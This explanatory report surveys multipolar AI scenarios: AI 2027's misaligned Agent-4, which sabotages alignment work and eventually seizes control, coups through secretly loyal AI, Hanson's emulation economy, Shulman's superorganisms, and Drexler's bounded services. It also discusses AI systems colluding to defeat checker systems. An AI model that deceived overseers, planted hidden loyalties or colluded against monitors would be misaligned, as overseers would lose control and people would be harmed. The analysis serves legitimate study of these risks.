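# Multipolar AI scenarios and the catastrophes they warn of

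## What a multipolar scenario is, and the single-leader scenarios it is set against

In a multipolar AI scenario, several actors hold artificial intelligence (AI) of comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. The actors may be companies, states, or AI systems acting on their own behalf. Today a handful of laboratories sell rival models, and if that remained true as the models grew far more powerful, the world would be multipolar. In a unipolar or single-leader scenario, one developer, state or AI system gains a lead large enough to decide the outcome for everyone else. An example would be a company whose AI designs better weapons than any army has and can break into any rival's computers.

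Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, which includes a chapter on multipolar outcomes. Some definitions are looser than the one above. *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara, 2024) requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. Since none ever has, the definition must also require comparable power, or it would cover nearly everything. A multipolar arrangement may also be temporary. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, thinks it could persist, but he considers it overwhelmingly likely that a single superintelligent agent's rule would last once established. If he is right, a multipolar world could still become unipolar, but the reverse would hardly ever happen.

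### How large a lead decides the outcome

Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group's guide to his book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An actor with such an advantage could choose whether to use it to set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

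The usual example is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggests that it could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. Another doubts this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States instead proposed international control of nuclear technology. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Stalin rejected the plan because the American side could easily outvote his own. The same article reports that Bostrom expects less restraint from a machine because an AI, unlike people, might be willing to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it.

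The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. A nuclear-armed state can ruin a rival, but it can't make the rival obey while the rival is able to strike back. The entry adds that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

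Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends a good deal on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Grace reports that in the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. How much a lead like that matters depends on how fast capability grows. In a toy calculation that treats capability as a single scale, a leader six months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes a fast takeoff in detail, with AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task by December.

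In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting any such advantage. He said new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling them than by hoarding them, and because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One commenter replied that a group could rule the world without outproducing it if it were strong enough to defeat the world's armies or skilled enough at theft. Christiano thought it more likely that others would use force to take the assets of a firm that suddenly became rich. But he granted that a very fast change in capability, especially an unexpected one, would bring a decisive advantage. The two sides therefore disagree mostly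 about takeoff speed, and much less about what a large enough lead would do.

One more term runs through everything that follows. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, pursues what the people it serves want. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant for fewer customer complaints. If it gets there by finding the fault in the product, it is aligned with the owner; if it gets there by hiding the complaint form, it isn't. (Institutions fail in the same way. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by striking patients off it.)

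### Developers, deployers and independent systems

People use "multipolar" for at least three different facts:

- Many developers: several organisations can each build AI near the best that exists.
- Many deployers: a large number of organisations run AI for their own ends, perhaps on models that they rent from two or three suppliers.
- Many independent AI systems: the systems themselves have separate goals, so that one may work against another.

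A scenario may have any one of these without the others. Grace points out that copies of a single AI could together outdo all of humanity's combined efforts and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. Its developer might sell versions to a range of organisations, each modified for the buyer's purposes, so there would be one developer and many deployers. *AI 2027* has several developers, with the followers three to nine months behind, and ends with one of them on top. The leading company also runs 300,000 copies of one model, which Kokotajlo and colleagues treat as a single collective with shared aims. The number of running copies is therefore a poor measure of how many independent systems there are.

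The distinction matters because different dangers depend on different counts. Competitive pressure to cut corners depends on how many developers or deployers are competing for the same thing. Whether AI systems could check one another depends on how many of them have goals of their own. If every bank and ministry in a country rented the same model, there would be many deployers, but they would all share any hidden fault in that model.

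### What a scenario is for

A scenario is a story whose writer fixes some assumptions and works out, step by step, what would follow. *AI 2027* grew out of about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the effort to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They call predicting the course of superhuman AI an impossible task but think it worth attempting, because a concrete story raises questions that a general claim would pass over and lets others see later who was right.

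Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, though. A story with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 12% chance of coming true as told. A reader can therefore fault the story by showing that one of its steps can't work, but not just by finding its ending improbable. Used this way, a scenario tests whether a mechanism could work, and writers can vary its assumptions as in an experiment. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), for example, keeps the dates of *AI 2027* and changes two main assumptions, one of them the size of the leader's lead. It also changes several smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the main two.

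A forecaster's most likely year for an event is easily confused with their median. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median is later than the mode when the forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, if someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over the decades after, their most likely year is 2027 but their median falls in 2029.

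*AI 2027* is named after the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, which here means roughly AI that matches top human experts across cognitive work). Its forecasters' median dates were later. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers take it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a large retreat. By January 2026 the medians had moved to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland, which in Kokotajlo's case is a smaller shift than the headlines implied. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)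 estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. These revisions have little effect on the scenario's mechanism, which depends on a fast takeoff that could begin in 2027 or in 2035.

### Takeover by a misaligned system

*AI 2027* is this report's standard story of a single misaligned AI. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, has 10%. OpenBrain decides early to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. By March 2027, 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra programmers bring diminishing returns. By September its successor, Agent-4,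 makes progress about fifty times faster, so a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress takes about a week. A two-month lead then equals eight or nine years of research at the ordinary pace.

The misalignment comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. The company has a written specification for their behavior but can't check whether a model has internalized it. Training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-3 learns to do what looks good to its overseers, but it isn't plotting anything. Agent-4's copies collectively understand that their goals differ from the company's, and they set out to build the next model to serve Agent-4.

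OpenBrain then more or less catches Agent-4. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4's alignment, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment research, as though they had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover. When the company's human alignment researchers hear of this, they circulate a memo arguing for concern, though each piece of evidence in it has a possible innocent explanation. DeepCent is two months behind, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose between continuing with Agent-4 and going back to a weaker model.

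*AI 2027* describes what follows from each choice. If the committee goes on, the government spreads the AI through the military and the civil service, and the AI cites the race with China as a reason to give it more control. The country rapidly builds robots under the AI's direction. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, it releases a biological weapon and kills everyone. If the committee slows down, the United States pools its leading projects, brings in outside researchers, and returns to models that reason in readable text, so that overseers can catch bad intentions as they form. The result is a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which happens to use its power fairly well.

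Much of this story depends on one contestable technical guess, that by 2027 the best models will think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues point this out themselves. If the models that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and they say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

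Although the story is classed as "unipolar", the leader has rivals throughout. The main argument against stopping is that a competitor is two months behind. The leader worries about its rivals because they are close, but they are still too far behind to restrain it.

### Seizure of power by the people in control

The slowdown ending is the more hopeful of the two, but it still leaves the fate of humanity to a committee. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario from the same team, sum up the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A group that controls a superintelligence might cement its position, and *AI 2027* notes that the group could then ignore the law, the public and even its former allies. In the later scenario, which describes what the team would like to see, the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence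 is delayed until 2040.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state by force needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the country, and their ability to refuse has long been a check on tyranny. Davidson and his colleagues argue that AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials removes the need for their cooperation, and they describe three ways this could lead to a coup.

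In the most direct route to a coup, a head of state or a general uses his authority to replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to him personally, so he no longer needs to persuade anyone to cooperate. Another route is for the head of an AI project to have its systems built to pass every security test while remaining secretly loyal to him. Military robots with such a loyalty could carry out a coup after the army had put them into service. The last route is exclusive access. If one project pulls far ahead, a few people inside it or in government may be the only ones with superhuman help in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they can use it to gain power until they are able to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues hold that all this could happen in an established democracy, and that a very small group, or one person, could do it.

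No historical case supports the argument, because no army has yet run without people. It depends on AI becoming able to replace them and on governments allowing it. If both happen, the rest follows fairly easily. The central difficulty in *AI 2027* lends some support to the part about hidden loyalties. If a company can't inspect a model well enough to find goals it acquired by accident, it will struggle to find a loyalty that somebody planted on purpose.

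A takeover happens because the AI doesn't do what its makers want, while a power grab happens because it obeys makers, or a few of them, who want the wrong thing. Making AI more obedient therefore lowers the risk of a takeover but may well raise the risk of a power grab, unless the AI obeys the law rather than a person. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government functions from several independent providers. The last two would deliberately make the world more multipolar.

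The two dangers also differ in how much they depend on a lead. Seizing power through exclusive access to AI requires one, and so does the takeover in *AI 2027*, where no opponent can stop the leading AI. But a ruler who fills his own army with loyal machines needs no lead over other countries, and could buy the machines on an open market. Keeping developers level would not prevent that kind of power grab, though it does seem to protect against the dangers that require a lead. Multipolar scenarios describe what could still go wrong when nobody gets that far ahead.

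## An economy of copied minds: Hanson's emulation scenario

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a future in which nobody takes over the world but people can no longer earn a living by working. He sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). He doesn't regard this future as a catastrophe, and much of the debate about it is over whether it would be one.

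An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, a laboratory would scan a brain (early scanning methods would destroy it), record its cells and connections, and run a computer model in which each small part responds to its neighbors as the original did. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Emulation could therefore arrive before anyone knows how to design a mind from scratch. An em would have the memories, skills and temperament of the original person, so it could do that person's job.

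Many different firms could own ems in this scenario. Nobody invented the brain, so any firm with a scanner, a volunteer and enough computers could enter the market. Hanson also assumes that brains are too complex to redesign beyond a few tweaks, which would stop any firm from suddenly making its ems far cleverer than everyone else's. He expects less variety among the ems themselves, with most wages going to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

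### Wages fall to the cost of another copy

The example in Hanson's 1994 article is a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which could start work at once, without a childhood or law school. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wage it could earn, even if it first had to pay off a loan for its computer. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage for contract lawyers falls, and the copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest she will accept. Other lawyers may find this appalling and refuse to copy themselves, but that makes little difference, because copies of a handful of willing lawyers can fill every post.

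Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage would end up at the cost of running one em, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If hardware and power for one em cost $10,000 a year, and 100,000 copies of a bookkeeper share a training cost of $1 million, training adds $10 per copy and the competitive wage is about $10,000. If hardware and power become half as expensive, the wage halves too, because an em that held out for more would lose its job to one that didn't.

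The book makes a looser prediction. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once laboratories have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks, so a wage of $40,000 would fit his prediction. Talented ems would earn little extra, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer be expensive.

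Ems on such wages would be poor, with almost nothing left after paying for their hardware. But they needn't be hungry, ill or in pain, and they could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings, though they might work twelve hours of every day they experience. Most would be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end.

### Speed and growth

Hanson said in an interview with MIT that the typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so in the example above such an em would cost $10 million a year and do a thousand years' work in that time, which is still $10,000 per year of work. Hanson therefore attributes little of the economy's growth to fast thinking and most of it to the ability to manufacture workers. Today a factory can make a machine in days, but it takes about twenty years to raise someone to operate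 it. Factories in an em economy would make the computers that workers run on, so the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of machines.

Hanson puts the doubling time of such an economy at a few weeks. He bases this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on a historical pattern that Bostrom also reports. By Hanson's estimates, the characteristic doubling time of the world economy was 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming society and 6.3 years for industrial society. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 140 times faster with industry, and another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts today's doubling time at about 15 years and Hanson's baseline for ems at a month or less. At one doubling a month,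 the economy would be 17 million times larger after two years, about as long as Hanson expects the em era to last.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, finds this absurd. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), he put the chance that emulation, once it existed, would make the economy double monthly at one in a million, and called that generous. He said that zoning rules alone could prevent it, and that every further acceleration would run into new obstacles. Hanson answered that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation might clear the obstacles because doing so could quickly let it dominate the world. That answer is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which nobody dominates. Two past jumps in growth are weak evidence for a third, and Caplan is probably right that regulation and scarce materials would slow things down. But the wage argument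 requires only that firms can build hardware fast enough to meet the demand for workers, which could happen even in an economy that doubled every two years.

### Living off capital

Suppose two bookkeepers each need $25,000 a year to live. Once an em does their work for $10,000 a year, no employer will pay either of them more than that. One has $100,000 in a fund invested in the em economy. If the fund keeps pace with an economy that doubles every year, she gains $100,000 in the first year, four times what she needs. If the economy doubles every month, she ends the year with about $410 million. The other has no savings, so he gains nothing however fast the economy grows, and he depends on charity or the state.

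Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain therefore depends on people either owning assets or receiving compensation. In 1994 he advised people to spread their wealth across funds and property, and perhaps to sell fractions of their future wages while those were still worth something. He proposed taxing ems and their copies to compensate people who failed to do this, but conceded that political systems have often failed to make such deals. People whom employers no longer need may also lose the political influence to demand compensation.

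### Bostrom's darker reading

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes starts from similar assumptions. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, he supposes that cheap substitutes for human labor arrive quickly, with little regulation and well-protected property. Much like Hanson, he concludes that human wages fall to around the price of the substitute and that capital owners become very wealthy.

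He is less confident that they would stay wealthy. Suppose the state, out of fairness, gives every new mind an equal share of a common pool. The minds that copy themselves most will soon make up most of the population, and the shares will shrink until they are barely enough to live on. Making parents pay for their own copies would prevent this. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines most people as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", perhaps unable to afford the medicine that would stop them aging. The guide considers this unlikely unless people lose much of their property or multiply very fast themselves.

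The more disturbing part of the chapter is about how competition could change the minds that do the work. When wages only just cover costs, an em that spends a tenth of its working time on music may be unable to pay for its hardware, and a more single-minded one will take its place. Hanson had already written in 1994 that selection would remove "frills" that don't contribute enough to long-term productivity. Bostrom goes further, suggesting that workers might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs until little remained of them as individuals. If conscious experience turned out not to be the most effective way to earn a wage, competition would remove that too, leaving an advanced civilization with nobody there to benefit. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each step saves somebody money. Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes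 a similar scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers".

No one knows whether skilled work requires consciousness. If it does, competition can't replace conscious lawyers with unconscious ones, and the most extreme version of the scenario, an economy with no conscious workers, fails. A milder version, in which the workers are conscious but joyless, requires only that enjoyment be unprofitable. That is uncertain too, because contented workers may work better. Hanson expects most ems to find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

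Hanson accepts that values would change. In an essay quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares readers who reject such a future to parents considering disowning a child, and asks them to look closely at the child's life first. He notes that foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industry. In the book he adds a factual claim that em minds are too complex to change much, and that their most entrenched human traits, such as those behind social life, would last longest. This holds only while brains remain poorly understood, and many fast-thinking ems would stand to profit from understanding them. Hanson also limits his forecast to the em era, which lasts a year or two of calendar time, so even if he is right, Bostrom's ending could follow soon after.

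### Would ems leave people their property?

Hanson hopes that people would live like today's retirees, whom younger workers could rob but rarely do. Ems would use the same courts, banks and contracts as people, so seizing human property would put their own at risk. In 1994 he argued that short people don't rise up and kill the tall because they couldn't be sure who would be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Since violence is more common between groups that live apart, he wanted ems to be fully part of human society, and he warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. That warning limits how much his own tax could support people without savings.

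In the Econlib exchange, Caplan objected that ems live very fast. He calculated that if each em generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk per calendar year is around 40%. This requires about 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39), or ten subjective years per generation at 1,000 times human speed. With 25-year generations the risk is about 18%, still alarming for a single year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what came after the em era.

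The calculation treats each generation's restraint as independent of the last, although institutions that have lasted a long time may be harder to overturn. However, Hanson expects the human share of total wealth to keep falling, which would make people less important to the courts that protect them but also less worth robbing. Neither economist has evidence for a particular figure. Caplan does establish that a level of safety that would satisfy human retirees might last only a few years by the human calendar.

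### Copies that act as one

The em economy might also stop being multipolar. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

A firm could save an em's state at its most alert moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but only ems that accept deletion would agree to it. Where wages barely cover costs, even a modest advantage would let these ems outbid self-concerned ones for hardware. The same method could keep workers loyal, since a copy that is soon replaced has little time to change its mind. A government could staff its whole army and police with copies of one trusted em.

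Shulman sees more than one way from there to a singleton. A country of superorganisms might outgrow the others or defeat them. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-concerned ems would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would rebuild its numbers from saved copies. Rival superorganisms could instead take a peaceful route, policing a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from each side and resetting the teams regularly so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He thinks enough such agreements could add up to a world authority, which might end the ruinous competition that Bostrom describes or impose a permanent tyranny.

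Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that property rights, contracts and trade could easily achieve most of these gains. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay its way, even if it isn't devoted to any group. Teams and firms share values much more than nations do, which suggests to him that agreement gets harder as groups grow. A firm that keeps making new copies from one saved mind also loses much of what earlier copies learned in their different jobs. He expects somewhat larger organisations than today's, but none that span the world.

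This argument is persuasive about ordinary business but less so about war, where no court can enforce a contract between the two sides. It also doesn't answer the treaty route, which requires only that each side can trust its own inspectors, not that the whole world share values. In his later book, Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems, which is a further reason for concern. A ruler could think faster than his subjects and put short-lived copies in the posts that require the most trust.

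### What carries over to AI workers

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. That now looks unlikely, because no laboratory has emulated a human brain and companies already sell AI systems that write software and draft contracts.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies the wage argument to intelligent machines in general. At first they raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs that remain, and later they can lower wages by taking most of the jobs. A company can copy a trained AI model as easily as an em, and it needn't find one willing to work for little. But while many people could volunteer for scanning, only a few companies can train a leading model, and a company without close rivals could charge almost as much as the human worker its model replaces. The price of AI labor would then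 stay well above the cost of hardware, and the company would keep the difference. The price would fall to hardware cost only if several developers competed, as in a multipolar world.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes as an opposing view, expects smart machines always to complement people. A doctor, for example, might become more of a friend and motivational coach to rich patients. He is right that there would still be gains from trade, but these guarantee only that people have something to sell, and they may not earn enough from it to buy food. His case is strongest where customers want a human being, and nobody knows how many jobs that would leave. Manual work may also last for a while. Hanson thought in 1994 that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies, and the same seems true of AI.

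Hanson's reassurances about values apply less well to AI systems. An em begins as a human mind, with a person's memories and attachments, while an AI system has whatever its training gave it. The brain's complexity can't preserve human traits in a system that was never a brain, so an AI economy might start out closer to Bostrom's economy without beneficiaries. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on competition among many AIs, discusses this worry, which it takes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". The speaker says of the many-AI case that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". Hanson's argument from shared institutions could still apply, and in 1994 he extended it to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. But it works only if the AI has property or rights to lose, and today companies own their AI systems.

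Shulman extended his argument to all intelligent software in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). The argument may fit AI better than it fits emulations. A company can already start any number of copies of a model from the same saved state and discard them after a task, without needing to find a mind that consents. Starting from the same state doesn't ensure that the copies will pursue a common aim, but it removes much of the difficulty that Shulman expected with ems.

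## Many bounded AI services instead of one agent: Drexler's proposal

Hanson's emulated workers are whole people, with memories and wishes of their own. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could do all the work in an economy without anything resembling a worker. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length study for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes superhuman ability spread across many services, each of which does one kind of task for a client. A service might translate documents, check bridge designs or look for security holes in software. Once the collection covers everything people can do, including creating new services, Drexler calls it comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In the slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he explained that the "C" in CAIS replaces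 the "G" in AGI, since the collection as a whole is general even though no single service has to be.

Drexler contrasts bounded services with an AGI agent, a single system that can do anything, has a lasting goal about the state of the world, and improves itself to achieve that goal. A bounded service delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any lasting goal would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and increase its own intelligence, because these help with nearly everything. Drexler replies that they help only with goals that reach into the indefinite future. A translation service finishes its task when it returns the text, and having more computers next year would not improve that text. Good translation requires some knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but Drexler sees no reason why this knowledge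 would lead the system to scheme. He thinks efficiency even reduces the risk, because a developer who optimizes a system for one task will remove computation spent on anything else, leaving none for planning world domination.

### Services that build services

Drexler argues that if AI keeps getting better, it will speed up and eventually automate every kind of human task, including those that make up AI research. AI will automate research one task at a time, so the scenario needs no breakthrough that produces a self-improving machine. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through. Each such tool makes the next one easier to build, and over time people move from writing code to describing what they want and judging the results.

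Progress could become very fast this way without any system rewriting itself. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous step comes when copies of one model build their successor to serve their own aims. Drexler divides that work among separate tools. One might design chips while another writes tests, and none has the job of improving itself. They produce fixed software that developers can test before release. In his example, a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from its own trips, because the manufacturer can pool data from the whole fleet, train a better driving system and send it to every car.

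General ability therefore lies in the pool of services as a whole. Suppose a hospital needs a service that recognizes a rare eye disease, and none exists. One service asks the doctors what they need, another assembles a candidate from existing image-reading parts, and others train it and try to make it fail. The hospital gets a program that can only read eye scans, but the pool can go on to build a different program for another customer's problem.

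Drexler's scenario has many separate AI systems but leaves the number of developers open. Either one owner or thousands could run the systems. Drexler expects the capacity for AI research to spread widely, but he grants that accelerating progress could also concentrate it.

### A tram network

Drexler mentions urban transport as a task that calls for broad knowledge, and his account of engineering design shows how services could divide up such a task. For example, a city might have $3 billion and ten years to build a tram network. One service talks with the council and residents, and another turns wishes such as "trams that reach the hospitals" into specifications for capacity, noise and cost. Planning services then draw on a library of earlier designs to generate several hundred layouts, and simulate each one. Separately trained critics check the best layouts. One looks for safety faults,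 another looks for errors in the cost estimates, and a third predicts which neighborhoods will object. The council sees perhaps five plans, each with its costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one.

Services that act in the world start work only after this. In a later version of the idea, Drexler gives them schedules, budgets and ways to hold them to account. One service might have $200 million and eighteen months to buy land, and its job ends once it has bought the land.

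The obvious weak point is the council's choice. If developers score a planning service by what eventually happens in the city, they reward it for overselling. Suppose layout A would be worth 100 points to the city, and the council would adopt it half the time after reading an honest account. Layout B would be worth only 70, but the council would adopt it 90% of the time after reading a flattering account. B then has the higher expected score, 63 to 50. Drexler's remedy is to score advice by the result it would have if the client followed it. The chance of adoption then no longer affects the score, so A wins by 100 to 70 and flattery doesn't help. He admits that this only fixes what developers train for. Where firms compete for customers, the most appealing advice may still outsell the best.

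### What stays dangerous

If services can deliver everything that an AGI agent could, Drexler concludes that there is little incentive to build one. He still expects someone to do it unless they are prevented, because many people want AGI for its own sake and services able to build anything would make it easier to build. But the agent would then appear in a world that already had superhuman security services, with a head start and far more resources. This is his answer to the danger of takeover, and it works only if people have used the head start to prepare.

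Most of the remaining danger comes from what people do with the services. Criminals can use them, armies can have them design destabilizing weapons, and companies can sell products that harm the customers who enjoy them. A council can choose badly even when all five plans it receives are honest. Drexler expects these problems to come sooner and be more severe than most people do, because automated research speeds everything up. Obedient services would also be useful to someone trying to seize power. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) relays another worry, which Drexler doesn't discuss, that services may be naturally better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profit, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something of value.

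### Why separate systems need not collude

In the tram network example, the council relies on AI critics to find defects in the plans. If the planners and critics secretly cooperated, the council might see five plans with the same hidden defect. Some people expect sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate this way by default, which would make it useless to have one AI check another.

Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and objectives, interact repeatedly and can observe one another's actions, especially if the scheme can succeed without all of them taking part. It is much harder among many different systems with opposed tasks, when each acts once, can't see most of what the others do, and can ruin the scheme by defecting. Ordinary engineering tends to produce the conditions that make collusion hard anyway. A developer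 who wants good answers will ask for rival proposals, add critics to find faults, and start each problem with a fresh copy that has no memory of the last one.

The proposal's safety depends heavily on the systems being different from one another. Suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of letting a deceptive plan through. If their failures are independent, the plan gets past all ten about 11% of the time. If all ten are copies of one model with the same flaw, it gets past them 80% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

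Drexler also considers systems so intelligent that they could deduce one another's existence and coordinate a deception without communicating. He answers that they would also deduce that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of exposing them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he later asked which conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI. His answer applies to systems that people have set against each other, but much less to rival AIs outside such arrangements, which might gain from making a deal.

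In August 2026 the AI-testing organisation METR and Redwood Research reported that many AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated and acted together (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents came from one developer and had a common objective, whereas Drexler's conditions call for diverse systems with opposed tasks, so the finding doesn't refute him. But large numbers, another of his conditions, evidently give little protection by themselves. A developer may also believe that its systems are separate when they aren't.

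### Customers who want agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against an older and simpler version of the idea, the "tool AI" that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some purpose. The tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they will be cheaper and more intelligent.

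His economic argument is that a person who must approve every action slows down the whole system. If checking takes half the time in each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The person may not improve the result either. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, human players for some years improved play considerably by picking the best of several suggested moves. Gwern reports that from around 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

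Agents should also learn better, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think gets more out of the same computing power. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, makes a similar argument from biology, where acting in the world helped organisms become intelligent, and warns that the same features make artificial agents risky.

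Drexler can accept much of this. His services include agents, and he expects machines to take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares. For strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one in moments. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows an immediate response. People can also set the objectives of AI research and watch for trouble from outside the research loop, so they needn't slow the research down.

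The reply is fairly strong for research and national strategy. It is weaker for a company's thousands of purchasing, hiring and pricing decisions, where speed matters somewhat and no single choice deserves a senior person's attention. The chess example is also a problem for Drexler, because letting a person choose from a menu helps only while that person can tell which option is best. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, and slow adoption by firms would keep people involved for longer, but he expects the pressure to remain.

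### Whether the parts can compete with a whole

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectual jobs well before any single system can do everything. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

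Some tasks are hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he can't see how an "understanding" service would pass that to a "writing" service. Even when tasks can be divided, the parts often need the same faculties, so one system may be more efficient than many. Something also has to combine the services. An overseer that could do this for any purpose would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long-term plans. It would closely resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid, and it could use every other service.

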